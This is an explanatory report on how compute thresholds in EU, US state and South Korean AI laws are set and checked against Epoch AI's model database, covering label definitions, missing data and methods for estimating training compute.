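# How definitions of frontier and notable AI models shape regulatory thresholds

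## Training compute, legal thresholds and lists of models

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to the most advanced models, which lawmakers have mostly identified by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union, South Korea and three US states have each set a threshold for training computation. Developers whose models exceed the threshold take on duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents, that usually do not apply below it.

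No theory determines the right compute threshold, so officials and their advisers choose one by checking lists of existing models to see which it would cover. They use the same lists to defend the threshold or change it. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the main list, a database of more than 3,500 machine learning models going back to 1950. Many developers do not disclose their training figures, so Epoch estimates much of the data. A law's coverage can therefore depend on who compiled the list and how accurate their estimates are.

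### What training compute measures

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and nudges the parameters so that the prediction improves. All of this comes down to multiplying and adding. One such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the training compute of a model is the total number of them that its training used. For language models of the usual design there is a good rule of thumb:

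training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six arises because each token requires about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) on the forward pass through the model, and about four more on the backward pass, when the program works out how to change each parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens thus needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Doubling both quantities gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU's main threshold. Reaching the American and Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP would take about 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion tokens.

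FLOP is a count of operations, but people often mistake it for a speed because chip makers rate their products in operations per second. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second. If one chip performs 10^15 operations per second, a cluster of 100,000 such chips running at 40% of top speed performs 10^26 operations in about a month. Performing that many every second would take a hundred billion of the same chips at full speed, so the Korean rule would apply to no one.

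### Why lawmakers count operations

Legislators care about how dangerous a model is. California's law, for instance, concerns the risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Nobody can measure that risk directly before the model exists, but a developer has to plan the amount of computation in advance because it must secure the chips before training starts.

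The California Department of Technology must advise the state's legislature on whether the definitions still fit. In doing so, it must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria because a developer can calculate the total for a planned run with one line of arithmetic, months before anyone could test the finished model. It is harder to verify because outsiders cannot determine the total from the finished model and have to estimate it from whatever the developer has revealed about the model's size, its data or its chips.

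The other reason is that compute has tracked capability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the prediction error of language models falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, and for some years the models trained with the most compute were, broadly, also the most capable. This correlation can weaken, because better data or training methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. California's legislators knew that compute was a proxy. In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, they conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too, and that this might call for another law.

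### The thresholds in December 2026

The table lists the compute thresholds that governments have adopted. Two of the American laws have been enacted but do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

| Law or guidance | Compute line | What crossing it does | Model or developer | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Creates a presumption, which the provider can contest, that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | The model; its provider carries the duties | Duties since August 2025 |
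| European Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate text, speech, images or video | Gives an indicative sign that the model is general-purpose | The model | Published July 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Strict boundary | The model sets the line; the developer carries the duties, with more of them above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
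| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Strict boundary | As in California, with the same revenue tier | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Strict boundary | As in California, with extra duties for large frontier developers | From January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 32, and Decree, Article 24 | 10^26 FLOP or more | Meets one of three conditions, all of them necessary | "AI", with model or system left open; the business carries the duties | In force since January 22, 2026, with a grace period of at least a year |

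The United States has no federal legal threshold for training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the least rigid of the main thresholds. A general-purpose model is legally one "with systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and training compute serves as evidence of that. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a training run passing 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that it will. In the same notice, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider has to make that case, and the Commission decides whether to accept it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

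The EU uses its lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help judge whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The figure comes from Commission guidelines, which are not binding law, and is only a first indication. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it lacks generality.

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is therefore excluded, however capable it is. The developer of a foundation model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations cannot avoid the classification by arguing that the model is harmless.

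The developer's duties come in two tiers. Any "frontier developer" must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations must therefore publish a transparency report but not a risk framework, while a giant company whose largest training run used 8 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to publish either.

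Under the Californian definition, a company becomes a frontier developer when it has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the test includes computing power that the company intends to use. A company can therefore qualify on the first day of training, before the model could appear on a list of released models.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, repeats California's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer almost word for word, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that first passed, as published by the New York State Senate, combined the 10^26 threshold with a second test, a compute cost above $100 million, and also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The amendment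 repealed those provisions. Accounts from 2025, such as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, describe the older New York text, so their comparisons of the two states no longer hold. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Registration of companies has already begun, according to a Korean news report by 김 (2026), *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, which adds that Australia is planning its own law.

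Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) traces most of the act's core duties to the Californian and New York laws, and the act uses the same 10^26 threshold for training compute. Its main new requirement, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out, is that large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year.

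With three states so closely aligned, developers face what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "a de facto national compliance standard". This is convenient for companies, but it also means that much depends on one number, the amount of compute used in training. If a developer's true training total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations and outsiders believe it is 7 × 10^25, they will misjudge its legal position in all three states.

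South Korea also uses 10^26 FLOP, but only as one of three conditions. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a briefing by a Seoul law firm, lists them as cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP, cutting-edge technology, and a likelihood of widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. The safety duties of Article 32 apply only to systems that meet all three, so a very large model may still be exempt because its likely effects are small. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that only a very limited set of advanced models would qualify. During the grace period, the science ministry will hold back on investigations and fines, except in grave cases such as a loss of life.

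South Korea had not settled which computation counts towards its total by the summer of 2026, when the ministry consulted on a draft notice. The draft counts all training-related computation, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose), but lets a company leave out operations that did not substantially contribute to the model's performance. BSA, a software industry association, objects in its response to the consultation, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), that the draft does not explain what a substantial contribution is. It also says the draft leaves unclear whether the duties attach to an AI model or to an AI system, meaning a product built on one or more models. A single language model can be used in hundreds of systems, so the number of covered systems could be very different from the number of covered models.

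BSA's other complaint would apply if, for example, one company trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer added 2 × 10^25. The total would cross the threshold, so the customer would take on every duty under Article 32, including assessing the risks from a training run it never saw, while the original developer would have none. BSA's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which have an interest in lighter rules, but the gap it describes is real.

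California's wording seems to give a different result in such a case. California also counts the original run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results), but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The customer in the example has used only a fifth of that amount, and the text does not make clear whether the original run may also be counted toward the customer's total.

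### Epoch AI's three labels

None of these laws lists the models it covers. Anyone who wants to count them has to use a database, where the categories differ from the legal ones. Epoch AI uses three labels in its database, and a model can carry any combination of them.

"Notable" is a judgement of importance. A model can qualify because it advanced the state of the art, is highly cited, has many users, is historically significant or cost a lot. Compute is not a direct criterion, and many notable models from earlier decades used less compute than a modern phone uses in a second.

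Epoch calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute on the day of its release. The compute needed to qualify therefore rises as developers build larger models, and a model keeps the label after larger ones overtake it.

"Large-scale" models are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, whether or not they are notable. This is the only label whose threshold matches a legal figure, the EU's indicative criterion for general-purpose models. The term can still mislead, because Shin & Kim use "large-scale AI" for the Korean category that begins at 10^26 FLOP, a threshold a thousand times higher.

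### Two meanings of "frontier"

The word "frontier" has different meanings in the statutes and the database. Statutes in the American states define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that stays fixed until a legislature changes it. The database uses a relative threshold, which depends on what other models existed at the time.

OpenAI's GPT-3 met Epoch's definition of a frontier model when it was released in 2020, but it would not have met California's. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by the rule of thumb its training took around 3 × 10^23 FLOP. That was among the largest training runs in the world at the time, but less than 1/300 of the compute California's definition requires. Increasingly, models will meet the legal definitions but not Epoch's. Once ten models trained with more than 2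 × 10^26 FLOP exist, a new model trained with exactly that amount will be a frontier model under California and New York law but not in Epoch's database.

The definitions differ in more than size. The state definitions cover only general-purpose foundation models, whereas a ranking by compute alone would also include a system that only plays games, if its training run were big enough. Epoch ranks a model at its release, but California's duties can begin earlier and also apply to models that a company uses only internally, which have no release date at which to rank them.

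The legislators had a relative idea of the frontier, close to Epoch's. They wrote that legislation should "track the frontier" while sparing smaller companies behind it, and the California Department of Technology must recommend updates that keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The legislature expressed this idea as a fixed number, presumably because a company can check a number against its own plans, whereas its place in a ranking depends on what its competitors are doing in secret. Unless somebody keeps adjusting the number, it will gradually stop identifying the models at the frontier.

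### From a list to a line

Setting a threshold, or evaluating an existing one, takes seven steps. The first is to choose which models to count. The second is to find each model's training compute, using the developer's published figure or, if there is none, an estimate. The third and fourth are to place the threshold and count the models above it. The fifth is to check for missed models, which may be capable models that needed little compute or models that were never on the list. Missing figures cause much of the trouble at this stage, so the sixth step is to collect better data, by legal compulsion if necessary. The seventh is to revise the definition.

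An error in either of the first two steps carries into the count. In a hypothetical set of five models, two have published training totals of 3 × 10^26 and 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a third has a total of 8 × 10^25 estimated by a group such as Epoch, and a fourth has a published total of 2 × 10^25. The fifth is missing from the list because its developer has disclosed nothing. A threshold of 10^26 appears to cover two models. If the third model actually used 1.1 × 10^26, the threshold covers three, and if the unlisted model used 2 × 10^26, it covers four, which doubles the count without any change in the law. If the 3.1 × 10^26 model is the 3 × 10^26 model with further training, and the person counting prefers to count each large training run once, the count falls to three.

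## Choosing the models to count

Epoch compiles its database to study trends in machine learning. Most of its rules suit that purpose, but several cause problems when a regulator uses the data to count models above a legal threshold.

### How a model enters the database

Epoch AI sets a low bar for including a model in its database. It requires reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning, a component that learns, and evidence that someone trained the model. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a learning machine from the early 1950s, has no paper of its own but is included because other sources confirm that it existed. A theoretical work on the same kind of machine is excluded because it contains no trained model.

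Epoch AI finds candidates in conference proceedings, literature reviews, benchmark results, news and company announcements. By September 2025, it was also running an automated web search every week, according to its *Data on AI Models*. Epoch usually adds prominent models within days of release but can take months to add less prominent ones, so a count made in December will lack some of those released in the autumn.

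Coverage also varies by field and period. The database held 3,545 models on June 13, 2026.

| Period | Language models | Vision models | Epoch's own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2018 | 1,801 | 536 | Most thorough, with a lag for the newest models; specialised fields such as audio generation are probably worse |
| 2010 to 2018 | 131 | 152 | Fair |
| Before 2010 | 215 models in all fields together | (included at left) | Quite sparse, drawn mainly from textbooks and reviews |

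The sparse record of early models does little harm here. Only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), so no model from earlier decades comes near a legal threshold. The lag in recording recent models matters much more because the large models are recent.

The mix of fields partly reflects which subjects Epoch has studied. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains that the full database includes models that staff came across while researching other subjects, including AI for biology. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student's analysis of Epoch's downloadable files, counted 375 biology models in March 2026, more than the 270 labelled as vision alone, but these counts do not establish that biology is the second-largest branch of AI.

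### What makes a model notable

By November 2026 the database had grown to 3,731 models, and Epoch AI had recorded a reason for notability for 1,128 of them, or 30%. A model needs only one such reason. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed six:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training compute cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater;
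- more than one million monthly active users;
- state-of-the-art performance;
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- notability at least as great as the other criteria require, in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

The first three criteria are numerical, though Epoch still has to find the numbers. State-of-the-art performance is harder to establish, because Epoch requires good reason to believe that the model was the best in existence at the time for a task of genuine interest. The usual evidence is a top score on a recognised benchmark, meaning a standard test that has at least 100 citations, or at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch can also accept other evidence, as it did for the weather model GraphCast, which was compared against a weather database that isn't a standalone benchmark.

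Historical significance covers models, including many early neural networks, that influenced later work without outperforming existing models at the time. Staff discretion covers other cases, such as a model that offers the best performance for its price on an important task but does not hold the record.

These last criteria are reasonable for a history of the field, but with them, nobody can reproduce the notable list from its published rules alone. If a statute used Epoch's list to define "notable model", part of the law's scope would depend on the judgement of a private organisation's staff.

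When a developer releases several sizes of a model, or several snapshots from one training run, Epoch prefers to enter the version that used the most compute and adds the others only if they are notable in their own right. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* described a field called "Exclude", which staff used to keep smaller models in a family out of statistical analyses so that one design would not weigh too heavily in the results.

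Listing only the largest version of a model is useful for plotting trends but can undercount the models a law covers. Suppose a developer separately trains three sizes of a language model, using 4 × 10^26, 1.5 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The first two are frontier models under California's law, and the developer must publish a transparency report when it releases each one, but the database may show only the largest. A count of developers would still be correct, because the largest version is enough to determine whether the company has crossed the threshold.

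### How the criteria have changed

Dated copies of Epoch's pages show that the criteria have moved several times since early 2024.

| Date | Citations needed | Training cost needed | Models counted as "frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024, guide | More than 1,000 | No cost criterion | No such label |
| September 2025, main data page | More than 1,000 | More than $1 million | Ten largest at release |
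| June 2026, documentation | More than 5,000 | More than $1 million or at least 1% of the costliest model, whichever is greater | Ten largest at release |
| November 2026, main data page | More than 1,000 | More than $1 million | Five largest at release |

The last row is more likely to reflect a page that nobody updated than a return to the old citation and cost rules. The FAQ on Epoch's main data page gave the older figures in July, October and November 2026, although the detailed documentation had the stricter ones by June. If staff follow the documentation, a regulator who reads only the main page will describe the list wrongly. But staff may be applying looser rules than the documentation gives, and the published text isn't enough to tell.

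The ten-model definition of "frontier" is also out of date. Epoch still used it in July 2026 but had cut the number to five by early October. A new model now doesn't qualify if five larger ones already exist, which widens the gap between Epoch's usage and the fixed definition in the state laws.

The number of models with the label has hardly changed. Malik found 137 in March 2026, when the ten-model wording was in force, and Epoch AI reported 138 in November. If Epoch had applied the narrower rule to past releases, many older models should have lost the label. Perhaps Epoch applies the rule only to new releases, or perhaps it was already using the narrower rule before it changed the wording.

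In May 2026, Epoch AI's changelog had three entries, dated June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. None mentioned the citation bar or the cost criterion. In the May 2025 entry, Epoch reported that it had "clarified" the criterion for the frontier label, but did not give the wording before or after. The cut from ten to five came later. Anyone comparing a notable list downloaded in 2024 with one from late 2026 therefore has to work out from old copies how much of the difference is due to the rules.

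### A cost bar that rises with the most expensive model

The change to the cost criterion matters most for legal thresholds, because cost is closely tied to compute. The old cutoff was $1 million. The new one is 1% of the record training cost when that exceeds $1 million, so it then rises with each new record.

If the record were $500 million, the bar would be 1 per cent of that, or $5 million. A new model that cost $3 million would have been notable automatically under the old rule, but would now have to qualify in some other way, even though neither its training compute nor the law had changed.

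Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 2-70B, a 2023 language model, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1.1 million. At that price, $1 million buys roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP and $5 million roughly 3.6 × 10^24. Under the old $1 million bar, models trained with between 10^23 and 7 × 10^23 FLOP were above the European Commission's indicative figure for general-purpose models but cost too little to be notable on cost. A $5 million bar raises the top of that range about fivefold, to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

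This is close to the actual situation. The highest training cost in the files Malik analysed was about $388 million, which would put the bar at $3.9 million.

Rising training costs and falling hardware prices both widen the gap between the cost criterion and any fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI estimated the training costs of 45 frontier models and found that they grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets developers cross a given compute threshold for less money each year. In September 2025, Epoch estimated that a training run at the EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars. If it costs $20 million, a model at the threshold will fail the cost criterion once the record training cost passes $2 billion. A record that starts at $500 million and grows by a factor of 2.4 a year will reach $2 billion in about a year and a half, and falling hardware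 prices would make the model fail sooner.

A model that falls below the cost threshold can still be included for its number of users or its benchmark results. Llama 2-70B would be included even without its cost label, because Epoch also lists it as highly cited, widely used and historically significant. It still has the cost label, though its $1.1 million cost is now well under 1% of the record, which suggests that Epoch compares a model with the record at the time of its release and does not remove the label later. The models most likely to be left out are competent but unremarkable ones from smaller developers, which hold no record and have fewer than a million users. Regulators are also less likely to learn about these models from other sources.

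The criterion also relies on sparse data. Epoch has cost estimates for only 225 of its 3,731 models, and the bar for every new model depends on the estimate for a single older one. If the $500 million model in the example had actually cost $250 million, the bar would be $2.5 million.

Raising the citation threshold probably affects a count of large models less. Among the models for which Malik had both figures, the correlation between training compute and citations was 0.00 (on logarithmic scales), so a stricter citation test removes models largely regardless of size. It does make it harder for academic models to qualify, since they more often depend on citations. The median model with a recorded citation count had 409 citations.

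### 324 models, or 156, or 84

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which forecasts model numbers to 2030, shows how selection changes the count. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. It considered 156 of them notable, and had a specific estimate of training compute for only 84 of those.

An official in Brussels who wants to know how many models pass the Commission's compute indicator for general-purpose AI could reasonably start with 324 and remove the models that are not general-purpose. Starting from 156 would leave out more than half of the known models, and starting from 84 would leave out about three-quarters. If the office planned its work from the lowest count, it would allow time for 84 checks when it needed to make at least 324.

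Going from 324 to 156 removes 168 models that Epoch does not consider important enough, a test that does not appear in the Commission's guidelines. Going from 156 to 84 removes another 72 because their training compute is missing from the data. This second loss is easy to overlook, because an analyst who filters the notable list for training compute above 10^23 will automatically discard the blank rows, some of which belong to very large models.

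The 84 models are suited to studying how compute is distributed, which requires a compute figure for each model, and Epoch builds its forecasts on data of this kind. The 156 are better for studying who makes influential large models. The count of 324 is the best of the three for estimating a regulator's workload, but it is a minimum because it includes only models that Epoch had found.

Epoch AI created its large-scale list with such uses in mind. *Tracking large-scale AI models*, which introduced the list in 2024, counted 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might exceed it but lacked confirmed training details. A training run of that size costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so a model can pass the compute threshold and still fall below even the old $1 million threshold. Because Epoch included unconfirmed cases, the list covers models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 that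 a filter on known compute would have excluded.

The share of large models that are also notable seems to have fallen since May 2025, when it was 48%. In March 2026 Malik found 491 models in the large-scale file, of which 157 (32%) were also in the notable file. Nearly all of the large-scale file's growth between those dates was in models that Epoch did not consider notable. Malik matched the files by model name, which may have missed some pairs, and the files may not have been equally up to date. Still, one would expect the share to fall as 10^23 FLOP becomes an ordinary amount of compute.

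The large-scale list's count of 521 models is probably another minimum, because Epoch has probably not yet checked or marked many recent releases. Between March and November 2026, the database gained 494 entries and the number of models with a recorded reason for notability rose by 196, but the number marked as possibly over 10^23 FLOP rose by only 20, from 501 to 521. Some of the newly notable models may be old or small, but it is unlikely that so few of the year's releases passed a threshold that GPT-3 passed in 2020.

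### Why the loss is smaller near the frontier

Epoch argues that requiring notability excludes few models near the top of the compute range. A very large training run meets the cost criterion at once, and the resulting model often sets a benchmark record and is likely to be public knowledge. A small model may take years to gain citations or users. Epoch therefore warns that, at thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the largest training run, the true number of models could be four or more times the number of notable models with known compute.

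Malik's figures support this. The notable file included 123 of the 137 models labeled frontier (90%), compared with 32% of the large-scale models.

But a fixed threshold does not stay near the frontier. The largest training run in Malik's data used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is only five times the American and Korean threshold of 10^26, so counting only notable models should leave out few models above it. It is 50 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch has found that the training compute of notable models grows about 4.4 times a year. If the largest run kept pace with that after March 2026, it would reach 100 times the EU threshold, the point where Epoch's warning begins to apply, by autumn 2026, and 100 times the 10^26 threshold in spring 2028. A list of notable models can therefore give a fair count when a law passes and a poor one a few years later, even if Epoch's criteria don't change.

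*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast of how many models will exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, also uses Epoch's notable models as its main dataset. Agreement between the two forecasts would therefore be little evidence that the list is complete.

Epoch's argument is weaker for the other reduction, from 156 models to 84. Missing compute figures are no rarer near the frontier, because leading developers have tended to publish fewer training details in recent years. Training compute was known for only 44 of about 70 notable base models from 2023. Epoch judged that including the rest would affect its forecasts much less than its assumptions about future investment do. That is fair for a forecast of hundreds of models in 2030, but perhaps ten models qualify in a count at 10^26 FLOP, so one missing figure can change the total by a tenth.

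### How Stanford's AI Index reuses the list

Many policymakers see these data through the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its figures on notable models from Epoch and warns that the dataset is "not a census". It attributes 50 notable models from 2025 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

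A country gets credit for a model if at least one author of the accompanying paper works at an institution there, so a model with authors at American and French institutions counts once for each country. The national figures can therefore add up to more than the total number of models. They are also a poor guide to what a national regulator will have to supervise. The EU's rules apply to models that companies place on the European market, regardless of where the companies trained them, so the Commission's workload depends little on how many notable models come from Europe.

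The yearly totals change because Epoch keeps adding older models. The 2025 edition reported 61 notable models for 2024, as quoted by R&D World. The 2026 edition, based on a snapshot Stanford took on February 12, 2026, reports 98 for the same year. It reports 95 for 2025 and concludes that fewer notable models came out that year than in 2024.

That conclusion is doubtful because the 98 models include about ten more months of additions, while the 95 are a first count. The first counts alone rose from 61 to 95. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) gave a first count of 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. Both countries' first counts rose in the following edition, although that edition describes a decline across all major regions. Changes in Epoch's criteria or search methods may account for some of the rise. Epoch's 2025 forecasting report compared the database with a year-old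 copy and found that the apparent decline in notable models began earlier in the old copy, as one would expect if counts for recent years are always incomplete.

The same delay affects the split between companies and universities. For 2025 the AI Index counts 87 notable models from industry (92% of the total), one from academia, five from collaborations between the two, and two others. Companies dominate large-scale training, but their expensive models also count as notable on the day of release, while a university's cheap model may need 5,000 citations, which take years to collect. In the research chapter of the previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), industry's share was nearly 90% for 2024 and only 60% for 2023. Some of that jump may be real, and some may come from academic models of 2024 that had not yet had time to qualify.

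Even small changes in these counts receive attention in South Korea. The country's count rose from zero in the 2024 edition to one in the 2025 edition, which Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* treated as a partial redemption after a humiliating result. When the 2026 edition listed five South Korean models, the science ministry complained of omissions and asked for further verification. Digital Today reported that the figure would rise to eight. Five of those eight came from a government-sponsored project, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*.

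Other countries' figures seem to have risen too. By June 2026, the AI Index totals were 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea, according to *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the Korean project. Those totals are up 18% for the United States, 17% for China and 60% for South Korea, whose ministry had checked the list for gaps.

Governments and companies have reasons to want their models on Epoch's list. The Korea Times (2026) describes the list as a benchmark for national and corporate competitiveness, and Stanford's country rankings include the number of notable models as an indicator (*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). In August 2026 the Korean ministry announced that all four teams then in its project had placed models on the list (김, 2026, *독파모 4개 팀 모두 해냈다…美 에포크AI '주목할 모델' 선정*). Epoch invites anyone to suggest a missing model, so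 a country that watches the list closely can expect better coverage, and part of the difference between two countries' totals may reflect how closely each one watches.

Being on the list also doesn't affect whether a law applies. Solar Open 100B, one of the eight Korean models, has about 100 billion parameters, and its developer, Upstage, trained it on about 20 trillion tokens. Even if training used every parameter for every token, the rule of thumb gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of the amount at which South Korea's safety duties can begin.

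## Finding training compute that developers do not report

Most compute figures for the largest models are outsiders' estimates. Some are close, but others could be wrong by a factor of 30, so a model near a legal threshold can fall on either side of it.

### How many figures are missing

Training compute was known for 44 of 70 notable base models in 2023 (63%), and that share seems to be rising. By Epoch AI's count, the number of models with a known figure has grown by 18% a year since 2010, while the total number has grown by 12%. If both trends continued, Epoch would have figures for 61 of 88 models in 2025 and 140 of 155 (90%) in 2030.

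These trends don't show that the gap is closing by itself. They can't both last, because projecting them two years further gives more models with known compute than models in total. The "known" figures also include Epoch's own estimates, so their growth partly reflects how much Epoch has managed to work out, and developers may be publishing no more than before.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP in training, the EU's main threshold. The list cites a total reported directly by the developer for only one of them, Inflection-2. That total was 1.0 × 10^25, and the EU's presumption applies only above 10^25, so the model's status is unclear if the developer rounded the figure. Epoch rated nine of the 33 entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries give no number, including those for OpenAI's o1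 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most capable models of their time.

Epoch found another 22 models that it believed were under 10^25 FLOP, but it could not confidently rule out that they were over. If all 22 were over the threshold, the count would rise from 33 to 55.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score AI companies on what they disclose, also found that training compute was among the subjects companies were least open about.

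### Counting the operations

If a developer has published a model's size and the amount of its training data, an outsider can use the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch prefers this method where the details allow it, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its documentation that covers missing figures. Two refinements make the formula more general:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens × epochs

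An epoch is one pass through the training data, so training for two epochs instead of one doubles the compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained for one epoch on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list.

Compute estimates for mixture-of-experts models should count only active parameters, because these models send each token through only some of their parameters. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^10 active parameters) × (2 × 10^13 tokens), or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. An analyst who mistakenly used the full trillion would get 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and put the model over the American threshold. Developers often advertise the total number of parameters,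 and some do not publish the active number.

### Counting the chips

Sometimes a developer says little about the model but something about the hardware. The estimate is then

training compute ≈ chips × training time in seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their top speed partly because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30% to 50%.

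Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of V100 time, summed across chips, but did not report the number format or the utilisation. Epoch assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, for which the V100's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. This gives a total of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the total would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

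The difference has no legal consequence for ImageGPT, but a similar one could determine whether a much larger model crosses a regulatory threshold. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, could perform 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at full utilisation. At 30% utilisation it would perform 7 × 10^25, and at 50% nearly 1.2 × 10^26. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and the dates of the run, but not the utilisation, couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the American threshold of 10^26.

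The number format can matter even more. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Epoch counts every operation equally, whatever the format, and California's definition likewise refers simply to integer or floating-point operations. A developer that switches to 8-bit training can therefore double the compute counted under the law while using the same chips for the same number of days. Epoch calculates that missing details about number format and chip settings could change the compute estimate fourfold for MedBERT, a medical language model trained on a single chip for a week.

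Developers' own figures may also need adjusting, because some papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch counts them as two, to match how chip makers rate their products, so it has to double such figures before entering them.

### Working backwards from test scores

The developers of many leading models have not disclosed the models' size or the hardware used to train them. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimates these models' training compute from their scores.

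Epoch collects models whose compute is known and plots their scores on one benchmark against their compute. It fits an S-shaped curve to the points, since scores level off near zero and near the maximum. It then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. After repeating this for each benchmark, it takes the median of the results. If a model's scores on three benchmarks correspond to 2 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate is 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

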